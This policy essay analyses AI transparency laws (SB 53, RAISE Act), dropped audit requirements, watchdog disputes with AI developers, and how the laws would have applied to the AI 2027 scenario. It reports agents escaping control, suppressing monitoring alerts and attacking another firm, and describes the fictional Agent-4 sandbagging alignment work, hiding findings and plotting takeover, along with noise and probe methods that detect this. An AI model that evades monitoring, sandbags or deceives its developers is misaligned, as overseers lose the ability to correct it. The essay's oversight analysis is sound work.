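Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in full, because a list of their software, the people with access and the known weaknesses would help a thief. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish much of this. But it argues that a security team should not be the only judge of its own work when its mistakes could harm people far outside the company, and that outsiders need to understand how much protection its measures provide.

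A company could meet both concerns by publishing the RAND security level of its most capable models, along with an outside assessor's verdict. For example, it might say that it was aiming for level 4 and that in January 2027 a named firm had found level 3 for training and level 2 for internal use. Separate verdicts would be useful because weights can be well protected during training but badly protected once hundreds of employees are using the model. RAND has already published the measures it associates with each level, so disclosing the level would give an attacker little technical help.

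Publishing a bad result might show attackers which company to try first. A country with a large intelligence service could probably work that out anyway, but a criminal group might not. The company could delay publication for a few months while it fixed the problem, provided it told the state office immediately.

A legislature would also have to choose one definition of each level, because otherwise two companies could both claim level 3 and mean different things. RAND asks whether a system can "likely" stop an attacker, while Dean requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. RAND warns that judging real systems against the levels is difficult and sometimes controversial, and it did not intend its lists as a compliance regime. More formal standards have begun to appear, including a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026.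 An assessor's verdict would still be an expert opinion, but readers would learn much more from it than from a list of ordinary precautions.

Better security makes an outside opinion more valuable because fewer insiders can contradict the company. Dean expects about 2,000 employees at the leading American developer to have access to its most important research secrets through 2026, falling to about 200 and then 100 during 2027 as the company tries to keep out spies. Most of the staff would then be unable to tell whether the company's public account was true.

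California would probably need a new act to require developers to publish security levels. New York's DFS office could consider them under its power to add publication requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would go further by having the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for protecting weights. A later RAND study of industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care lists security requirements among the foundations of an effective regime, along with capable institutions, compliance checks and enforcement.

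## Who checks that the disclosures are true?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone independent to check what a developer publishes or files. An attorney general can sue if a developer makes a false statement or doesn't follow its own framework, but has to learn about it first, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Legislators in both states considered annual audits and dropped them.

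### How audits left both bills

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for less than two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added it on 16 July 2025, following the California Report's advice on third-party assessment. From 2030, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether a large developer was complying with its own safety protocol. The committee chose 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

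Legislators had removed the audit requirement by 5 September. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among thirteen ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It did not say which opponents had objected to audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the whole bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. No audit would have taken place for more than four years, so opponents presumably objected to the principle, or to a clause that a later legislature could easily have changed to take effect sooner.

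California also lost several requirements that would have let outsiders check some claims without an audit. Under the July text, a company would have had to publish:

- how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments;
- how much time and access it gave outside testers before a release, and whether they were independent;
- any limits it placed on what those testers could tell the public or the government;
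- its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

As enacted, SB 53 requires companies only to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could name a respected testing firm in its transparency report without disclosing that the firm had two days with the model and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The bill's July text would also have required companies to publish risk assessments of internal models, but legislators made those assessments confidential.

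New York dropped its proposed audit requirement earlier, and no legislator appears to have given a public reason. In their report of 17 June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that would require annual third-party audits. But the RAISE Act that New York's Legislature passed that month only required developers to review their own protocols each year. Some summaries wrongly attribute the change to the March 2026 amendment. MultiState confirms that earlier drafts required audits and the final act does not.

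### What a reader can check from outside

Companies must still describe how they use outside assessors, and large ones face a penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But false statements are hard to detect. Suppose a developer reports that it spent two weeks testing a model for deception and found nothing, when it actually spent two days. The transparency report would look the same either way. Cal OES wouldn't know either, because the only risk assessments it receives are summaries about internal use. The people who ran the tests would know, and California law would protect them if they told the Attorney General. If they kept quiet, the false statement would probably go uncorrected.

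Outsiders can check disclosures more effectively when the evidence is in public documents. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, compares companies' safety policies with what they publish when they release models. It first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect.

That dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

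OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that this model did not. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

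Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. Neither did the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz or the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, according to the Midas Project's own account (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Gallagher adds that OpenAI announced in the safety report's introduction that it was activating the safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

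The company benefited from the ambiguity it had created. Courts often interpret an unclear contract in favor of the party that didn't draft it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced one since.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

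The Midas Project's later accusation was easier to follow, because by then OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and the European code of practice. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations in 2026. It seems to have made the accusation in a published analysis, not a formal filing, and SB 53 gives groups like it no right to sue.

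OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices match particular regulations. When it announced that framework in May, OpenAI had similarly said it applied relevant parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

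This answer is fair on cyberattacks, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical and described the tests behind the rating, which was more useful to readers than a tier number. The answer is poor on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. The complaint about harmful manipulation probably has the weakest legal basis, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

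If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and left them out of its system cards, the question is whether it published the summaries that SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, it probably broke its own framework. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published documents which happened.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have acted publicly on the accusation. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That could include the missing tiers, but the notice is about cybersecurity incidents and does not refer to the tiers.

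Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. In 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later released one that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance, but at first relied on its evaluations of the older model.

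| Release | What critics compared | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | A published score of 71.9 per cent with a published limit of 50 | Very little, since both numbers were public |
| Google's updated Deep Think | A jump from 31.1 to 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test with the promise to evaluate again | The additional evaluations Google later said it had done |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | The safety report with the Preparedness Framework | Whether the model could work alone for long periods |
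| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The system card with the Frontier Governance Framework | Whether OpenAI had assigned risk tiers privately |

In all four cases the critics found a mismatch between public statements. They did not catch a company misreporting a test result and had no means of doing so. Their method also works best on companies that make precise promises, so a company can avoid this kind of criticism by promising less. The case against xAI was the clearest because xAI had committed itself to a number, and the case over Astra was possible only because OpenAI had promised tiers. Gallagher considers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework much thinner than its voluntary policy because it defines tiers without attaching binding precautions to them.

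### What the Attorney General learned about OpenAI

Bonta can demand documents that the Midas Project cannot. In his investigation of OpenAI, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, the company had not disclosed roughly two-thirds of them, even though it had disclosed more than most of its competitors.

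Even with subpoenas, Bonta says he has learned little about the rest. He alleges that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that his office, while investigating and suing the company, asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

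OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He had earlier told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

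Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53's duty to follow stated policies covers only the framework a company publishes, and a company can have many internal policies that it never publishes. Xinhua reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, and he has named two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI misled. For a company this size, the court orders Bonta wants would matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific safeguards, which SB 53 does not.

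The lawsuit also gives developers an incentive to keep problems quiet. The Associated Press notes that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer that found the same problem and didn't report it would have given him nothing to cite. Mandatory audits would reduce the advantage of silence, because auditors would question the silent companies too.

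An auditor might also have found some of the weaknesses before July. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. An auditor with access could have asked who was watching the tests and how long an escape would go unnoticed. These are ordinary questions that don't require any advance in AI research.

### Is the audit profession ready?

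The California committee thought in 2025 that the profession would need until 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made this argument more fully about OpenAI's proposals for governing frontier AI, which include third-party audits. It argued that the most important requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, ways to measure loss of control and AI self-improvement, and a supply of certified assessors. It expected these to take several years to build.

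The lack of definitive tests is a strong objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe. For example, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy, so an auditor would have had to rely on the same imperfect tests or invent better ones.

This objection is much weaker against audits that check whether a company did what it claims to have done. To find out whether OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, an auditor would need to ask for only one document. Auditors could also check that a company tested the version it released, that its published results match its internal records, and that its redactions hide only what it claims they hide. The July 2025 version of SB 53 called for roughly this kind of audit, so the committee may have been too cautious in waiting until 2030. METR's month-long pilot at four companies suggests that at least one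 outside group could already do harder work than this, although a single group could not audit the whole industry every year.

Gallagher thinks an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably conclude that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. Audits could even make frameworks weaker, since each demanding promise would give a company another way to fail. Gallagher prefers the model of financial auditing, in which companies follow accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit that answers to a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods.

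Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 proposal with Kokotajlo, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the best ones. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write technical standards but does not want companies to write them either. Licensed standard-setters might satisfy both, but nobody has created them yet. Disclosures can be checked for false statements before such standard-setters exist.

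### Newer plans for independent checks

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, two years before California's abandoned audits would have begun. If the length of tasks the best models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would be 64 times its early 2026 level by the start of 2028 and 4,096 times that level by the start of 2030. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but if auditors wait until they are ready, they may have to audit very different systems.

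In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two more California bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI systems, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 began as a plan to make AI auditors register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. She chaired the committee that had added audits to SB 53. If the final laws kept those designs, California would be building up the auditing profession without making any frontier developer hire an auditor. That would partly answer the Institute for Security and Technology's objection by increasing the supply of certified assessors, but a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

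Some companies have promised closer scrutiny than any of these laws require. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator present all year could see a model during training or early internal use, while a yearly auditor might arrive after the company had replaced it. In the 2024 interview, Kokotajlo wanted someone from outside to inspect the training process, and these pledges are the nearest any company has come to that.

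| Measure | Who checks | When | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as the committee amended it in July 2025 | Third-party auditor | Every year from 2030 | No, but legislators dropped it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand | Whomever the company chooses, if anyone | Whenever the company decides | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | No |
| METR's pilot | METR | One month in early 2026 | Yes |
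| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Promised in September 2026 | Yes |

Access matters at least as much as the timetable. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the attack on Hugging Face, and in METR's pilot the companies decided what to redact. An embedded evaluator who could not choose which records to read, or could not warn anyone outside, would be a weak check on the company.

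A company could also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its implied commitment to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their promises firmer by specifying, in the frameworks they publish under SB 53, who the evaluators are and what they may see. Ending the arrangement without changing the framework would then violate SB 53. The companies could still change their frameworks, but they would have to publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

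The Carnegie Endowment's November report supports stronger checks in general terms. Ziosi and her co-writers want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its release. They overstate SB 53 when they describe it as a law under which government verifies companies' claims, because it gives officials no express right to see an unredacted framework and provides no inspectors. The state may be gaining some of the necessary expertise, since one of the co-writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

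New York's DFS office can consider additional disclosure rules without a new act. It could ask for some of what California cut in 2025, such as how long outside testers had with a model, what they could not examine, and whom they could not tell. Readers could then distinguish a month of testing with full access from two days under a non-disclosure agreement, though such a rule would not prove that a company's results were true.

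## What would the two laws have revealed in the AI 2027 scenario?

If SB 53 and the RAISE Act had applied to the company in *AI 2027*, each state would have received a confidential summary of the risks of its internal models by the end of March 2027. Neither law would have given the public any information about a particular model until July, and then only about a weaker one. Neither would have required a report when China stole the company's best model.

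### The plot

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo and his four co-authors describe OpenBrain, a fictional company with an office in San Francisco. OpenBrain trains its public model Agent-0 with 10^27 computing operations, ten times the threshold in both laws. It earns 35 billion dollars in 2026, seventy times the revenue threshold, so it would clearly count as a large frontier developer. The story came out several months before Newsom signed SB 53, and state reporting plays no part in it.

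OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research. *AI 2027* measures this by comparing how fast the company improves its training methods with how fast it would without AI. Agent-1 makes this progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast in January 2027. The safety team finds that, if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, supposedly because of the danger but really to concentrate on research. A footnote counts 200 company researchers and 50 federal officials who know what Agent-2 can do, and some of the insiders are Chinese spies.

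China steals the weights in February. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and by June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In July its American competitors release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3.

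By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and there are signs that it is sabotaging the research meant to keep AI systems aligned. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* has an ending for each result. If OpenBrain continues, Agent-4's successors wipe out humanity in 2030, and if it slows down, people stay in control.

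### What each law would have required

The table assumes that OpenBrain obeys both laws, sends its risk summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, and does some of the work on each model in New York. For the proposals, it assumes that OpenBrain's safety plan lists self-replication and automated research as major capabilities, and that the company has already reached the scores that would trigger Kokotajlo's 2025 measures. Because the story gives only the month of each event, the September deadlines are the latest possible, assuming OpenBrain learns of the evidence on 30 September.

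| Event | California | New York | What the public learns by law | What the 2024 and 2025 proposals would show the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027: OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house | Risk summary to Cal OES by 31 March | Risk summary to the DFS office by 31 March | Nothing | 2024: notice of its new abilities, redacted safety case. 2025: its scores, access for outside researchers |
| February: China steals Agent-2 | No report | No report | Nothing | 2024: nothing. 2025: perhaps a revised safety case |
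| March to June: Agent-3 takes over most research | Summaries by 31 March and 30 June | Summaries by 31 March and 30 June | Nothing | 2024: notice in March, redacted safety case. 2025: new scores, access to Agent-3 |
| July: OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | Public transparency report by release day | Public transparency report by release day | Summary of the risks of Agent-3-mini | Little that is new about Agent-3 |
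| August: allied governments get access to Agent-3 | Arguably, a public transparency report | Arguably, a public transparency report | Perhaps that Agent-3 exists | Little that is new |
| September: evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving OpenBrain | Summary by 30 September; incident report by 15 October, if the evidence qualifies | Summary by 30 September; incident report by 3 October, if the evidence qualifies | Nothing | 2024: notice of Agent-4's abilities, redacted safety case. 2025: access to Agent-4, open criticism by staff |
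| October: the leak | No new duty | No new duty | Nothing; the newspaper reveals Agent-4 | Little that is new about Agent-4's abilities |

The New York column may overstate what the RAISE Act would have revealed. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The only office mentioned in the scenario is in San Francisco, and nothing places Agent-2, Agent-3 or Agent-4 in New York. If OpenBrain kept them out of the state, the column would be empty except in July, when New Yorkers could use Agent-3-mini. A company could deliberately keep its models out of New York to avoid the act.

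Anyone could have read OpenBrain's frontier AI framework all year, but the framework would not have had to mention any of these models.

### How much happens between summaries

Each three-month summary would cover more progress as OpenBrain speeds up. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's algorithmic progress at 3 times the normal speed in January, 4 times in March, 10 times in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. If each speed lasts until the next one listed, the March summary would cover 10 months of ordinary progress, the June summary 18 months, and the September summary 85 months, or about seven years. These figures leave out gains from extra computing power, which AI 2027 treats as the other half of AI progress.

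The deadlines for reporting incidents have the same problem. At Agent-4's speed, a company would make five months of ordinary algorithmic progress in New York's 72 hours and about two years of it in California's 15 days.

The March summary should have included the finding about Agent-2's ability to escape, since evading a developer's control is one of the routes to catastrophe that both laws list. The laws require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even a reassuring one. OpenBrain would therefore have had a poor case for omitting the finding on the grounds that its tests showed only what Agent-2 could do, not what it would do, and that the risk was not "foreseeable and material". But OpenBrain would not have had to report that Agent-2 had tripled the speed of the company's research.

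The summaries would have told the White House little, because OpenBrain briefs federal officials on Agent-2 in February. They could have told Congress more. In a footnote, AI 2027 lists Congress being "too out of the loop" as one reason it cannot stop the company, and Congress reacts to Agent-4 only after the newspaper story. New York's DFS office, unlike Cal OES, has clear power to pass summaries on, presumably to Congress too, so it could have warned legislators in April. But an official in a three-month-old office would have had to see why the summary mattered and be willing to annoy the White House.

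### Does the evidence against Agent-4 count?

In September, OpenBrain's Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly. Probes, which are tools that look for particular kinds of thinking inside a model, also indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover while doing unrelated work. Researchers present the evidence in a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial, and the probes are known for false alarms.

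Agent-4's behavior would be reportable only if it had deceived OpenBrain to get around the company's controls or monitoring. OpenBrain could argue that Agent-4 had touched neither and had only done some research badly. But that research was supposed to reveal whether models like Agent-4 were trustworthy, and spoiling the part that might expose it is a way of defeating monitoring. AI 2027 tells readers that Agent-4 is doing this, but in September OpenBrain can only suspect it.

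OpenBrain might also make a weaker argument that the noise test falls under the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, because the test is meant to catch models that underperform on purpose. The exception makes sense for what the story calls honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The noise test does not tempt Agent-4 to do anything, and the probes raise alarms during its ordinary work.

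The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the suspicion is right, the risk has plainly increased, because 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running and the model handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. But two clues that might have innocent explanations are weak evidence that it has. In California, OpenBrain's lawyers could reasonably advise that the company had a suspicion but had not discovered an incident.

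New York's law is better suited to this situation because a reasonable belief is enough to start its reporting deadline. Some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers, who understand the evidence better than almost anyone, believe that Agent-4 is working against the company. OpenBrain should therefore report in New York but could probably wait for firmer proof in California, although the company itself would decide whether to report in each state.

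OpenBrain gets firmer proof only if the committee votes to slow down. It then isolates older copies of Agent-4 and asks each one the same questions about its research. Their answers contradict each other, and the researchers learn that Agent-4 had hidden discoveries so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. That would meet the test in both states, because the hiding took place during normal work even though the interrogation exposed it. But OpenBrain learns this in October, after the newspaper has published the memo's main claims. If the committee votes to continue, a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain could maintain that it never discovered an incident.

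Officials would be more likely to find out from the September risk summary, which has to cover assessments of catastrophic risk whether or not anyone has proved deception. OpenBrain might argue that the memo was the opinion of a few employees, not a company assessment. But a summary that called Agent-4 safe and omitted the memo could break the ban on misleading statements.

Agent-3's behaviour in the spring is less likely to qualify. It covers up its failures and, before the company trains it to be honest, sometimes invents data. It does this to get better ratings, and nothing suggests that it is trying to escape OpenBrain's controls.

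### The theft, the smaller model and the allies

OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-2 the same morning and tells the White House. Neither law requires it to tell a state, because nobody has been hurt. DeepCent, the Chinese company that gets the stolen weights, is only two months behind OpenBrain by August. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, AI 2027 describes no deaths from AI until 2030, by which time no state office would be left to receive a report.

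The laws' clearest success would have been the transparency report on Agent-3-mini in July. OpenBrain gives the model to outside evaluators a week before release. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at teaching amateurs to make them. OpenBrain would have had to summarise its own assessments and the extent of the evaluators' involvement, though it could have redacted details that endangered the public. Whether it also had to include the evaluators' preliminary results would depend on whether their tests were part of its framework.

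OpenBrain might claim that the laws did not cover Agent-3-mini, because the company makes it by distillation and the final RAISE Act dropped the clause that covered distilled models. Coverage would then depend on the computing used to train it, which AI 2027 does not state. But the threshold of 10^26 operations is only one fortieth of the computing AI 2027 gives for Agent-1, so a model this capable would probably pass it anyway. The report on Agent-3-mini would not have had to discuss Agent-3, so readers would have had to infer from the word "mini" that a larger model existed.

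In August, the White House gives America's Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to copies of Agent-3 through an API. The allies apparently get the model to use, not to evaluate, so on a literal reading of both laws OpenBrain has deployed Agent-3 and would owe the public a transparency report two months before the leak. OpenBrain would answer that the government granted the access and that the matter was secret. A court might well agree, though the state would have an argument for requiring the report.

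The same issue comes up again if OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is in internal use by November, and powerful members of Congress and military leaders can talk to it in December. The public gets it only in 2028. *AI 2027* says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control, so it matters whether a transparency report was due that month or in 2028.

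In August OpenBrain also assures the President that its systems are fully obedient, although its tests in April could not establish whether Agent-3 was aligned. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers private statements as well as public ones, so the assurance could break the law. OpenBrain would have a good-faith defence, because most insiders believed that the training had worked. The Attorney General would also first have to find out what the company had told the President.

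### What fuller disclosure would have changed

Under the 2024 proposal, the public would have learned in January that OpenBrain had a model that might be able to survive on its own outside the company. That is six months before the release of Agent-3-mini, and at least two months before the company had to report anything to officials in Sacramento or Albany. In April, OpenBrain would also have had to publish a safety case for Agent-3, explaining why it trusted a model whose alignment tests were inconclusive. In the story, it expects doubters to prove their case instead.

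Neither proposal requires a company to announce a theft. The 2025 proposal might have revealed the February theft of OpenBrain's weights indirectly, because OpenBrain would have had to keep its safety case up to date. If the case relied on nobody else having the weights, OpenBrain would have had to revise it after the theft, but could have redacted that part.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 proposal would also have let at least ten thousand outside researchers study Agent-4, whereas in the story only ten alignment researchers have access to OpenBrain's secret work. But the proposal offers access only through an API, which could not have produced either of the September clues, because adding noise means altering the weights and probes read a model's internal activity. Outsiders could have compared answers from many separate copies, which is roughly how OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in the slowdown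 ending. To add noise or use probes, they would have needed a more elaborate service that ran their experiments inside the company.

OpenBrain also updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a safety case would often describe a version that the company had already replaced. The proposals do not specify how much a model has to change before the company must revise the safety case.

Under the 2025 proposal, the researchers who wrote the memo could have published their criticisms in September without the company's approval. Under SB 53, they could have legally and safely taken them to the Attorney General, since they almost certainly count as covered employees, but their report would not have been public. In the story, the public outcry after the leak brings congressional subpoenas and pushes the government to set up the oversight committee.

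### Federal secrecy and a company that breaks the law

Federal involvement could have prevented much of the disclosure under SB 53. The law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, and OpenBrain has a contract with the Department of Defense. The President adds security requirements to that contract in February, before the first summary of 2027 is due. By May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the models. If it also barred OpenBrain from describing Agent-3 to state employees without clearances, Cal OES might have received very little. The RAISE Act has no exception for contracts, but federal secrecy law would still override it.

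AI 2027 anticipated something like this. A footnote on why OpenBrain wants good relations with the White House says the White House can help "by preempting state legislation". A federal order could also have prevented the fuller disclosures, unless Congress had required them.

The new clearance rules also give OpenBrain a chance to dismiss employees who sympathise with AI safety, whom it fears as potential whistleblowers. SB 53 does not clearly protect employees dismissed before they have reported anything, and OpenBrain could blame the federal contract for the dismissals.

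OpenBrain might also have ignored the laws. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about 15 minutes of its 2026 revenue. The leak would have made ignoring them riskier, because an attorney general could have compared the memo with the company's summaries, but the memo did not leak until October 2027.

### Which results depend on the plot?

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story and cannot show that secrecy would lead to disaster. Its authors favour disclosure, so it is not surprising that outside researchers help to expose the dangerous model in the story. The forecast does draw on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It also warns that its predictions are much less certain after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

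If the year's events took five years, each state would receive about 20 quarterly summaries, and officials would have time to ask questions. If they took ten weeks, each state would receive at most one summary.

Other results depend on OpenBrain catching Agent-4. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would, in which case there would be no incident report and no memo to leak. It also predicts that Agent-4 would reason in a form that people cannot read. If such models still reasoned mostly in English, OpenBrain might find a written plan to deceive it, and the argument about whether the evidence qualified would be much shorter.

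Competition would also affect how much the laws revealed. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini when its competitors are catching up, and each release would require a public report. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Closer rivals might make OpenBrain release its models sooner, so the public would learn more under the existing laws. Or all three companies might use their best models for research before releasing them.

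In any scenario like AI 2027, where the crucial models stay inside the company and the theft hurts nobody, the public would learn just as little about the models and the theft. Officials would still depend on what the company told them.

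## Would the fuller disclosure do more good than harm?

Most of the ten requests would probably do more good than harm, because a company could meet them without revealing how it builds its models. The case is weaker for two requests that Kokotajlo made alone in 2025, the public leaderboard of internal scores and access for ten thousand outside researchers, because both could help competitors. Some of the best objections come from Kokotajlo's own earlier opinions and from inside the AI Futures Project.

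### Support from people who doubt short timelines

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but wrote the 2024 proposal with Kokotajlo. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought some AI risks were overblown because institutions adopt new technology slowly, even when it works. But he had started writing about AI because he feared that only a few powerful organisations would have superintelligence. He defended open-source AI for the same reason.

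His distrust of regulation also led him to support disclosure. He thought nobody could write good detailed rules for the next few years, and that rules often worsen the problem they address. He expected better information to improve the incentives of companies, employees and policymakers without anyone having to know the right rules in advance. He also took Kokotajlo's warnings seriously because Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had described 2024 so accurately, although Kokotajlo admits it greatly overestimated AI propaganda and censorship.

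Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of short timelines than Ball. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors, including Kokotajlo, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. All five agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about capabilities, models' guidelines, safety techniques and incidents should reach the public quickly. They also wanted independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and detailed reports on why developers believe their systems are safe.

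The essay does not mention a leaderboard or mass access to internal models, or weigh the costs of disclosure. Still, it makes the disagreement over timelines less important than it first seems. Someone who expects slow progress loses less from late disclosure but may still want the information.

### Would announcements make rivals race harder?

Kokotajlo once thought that disclosure would speed up rivals, but he now believes they are already going about as fast as they can. A commenter on his 2025 essay replied that this might be true of China but not of everyone. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they and open-source developers could learn something new from publication. Published results might show them which research is promising and help them raise money, and access to a model would let them train their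 own models on its answers.

Another commenter answered that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public lacks a credible source and so can dismiss reports of dangerous progress as hype. On this view, protecting a company's lead achieves little unless the company would spend the extra time on safety.

The first commenter accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would reduce it. He also worried that the companies with the best security might be the most careful, in which case a general duty to disclose could pass their ideas to more reckless competitors.

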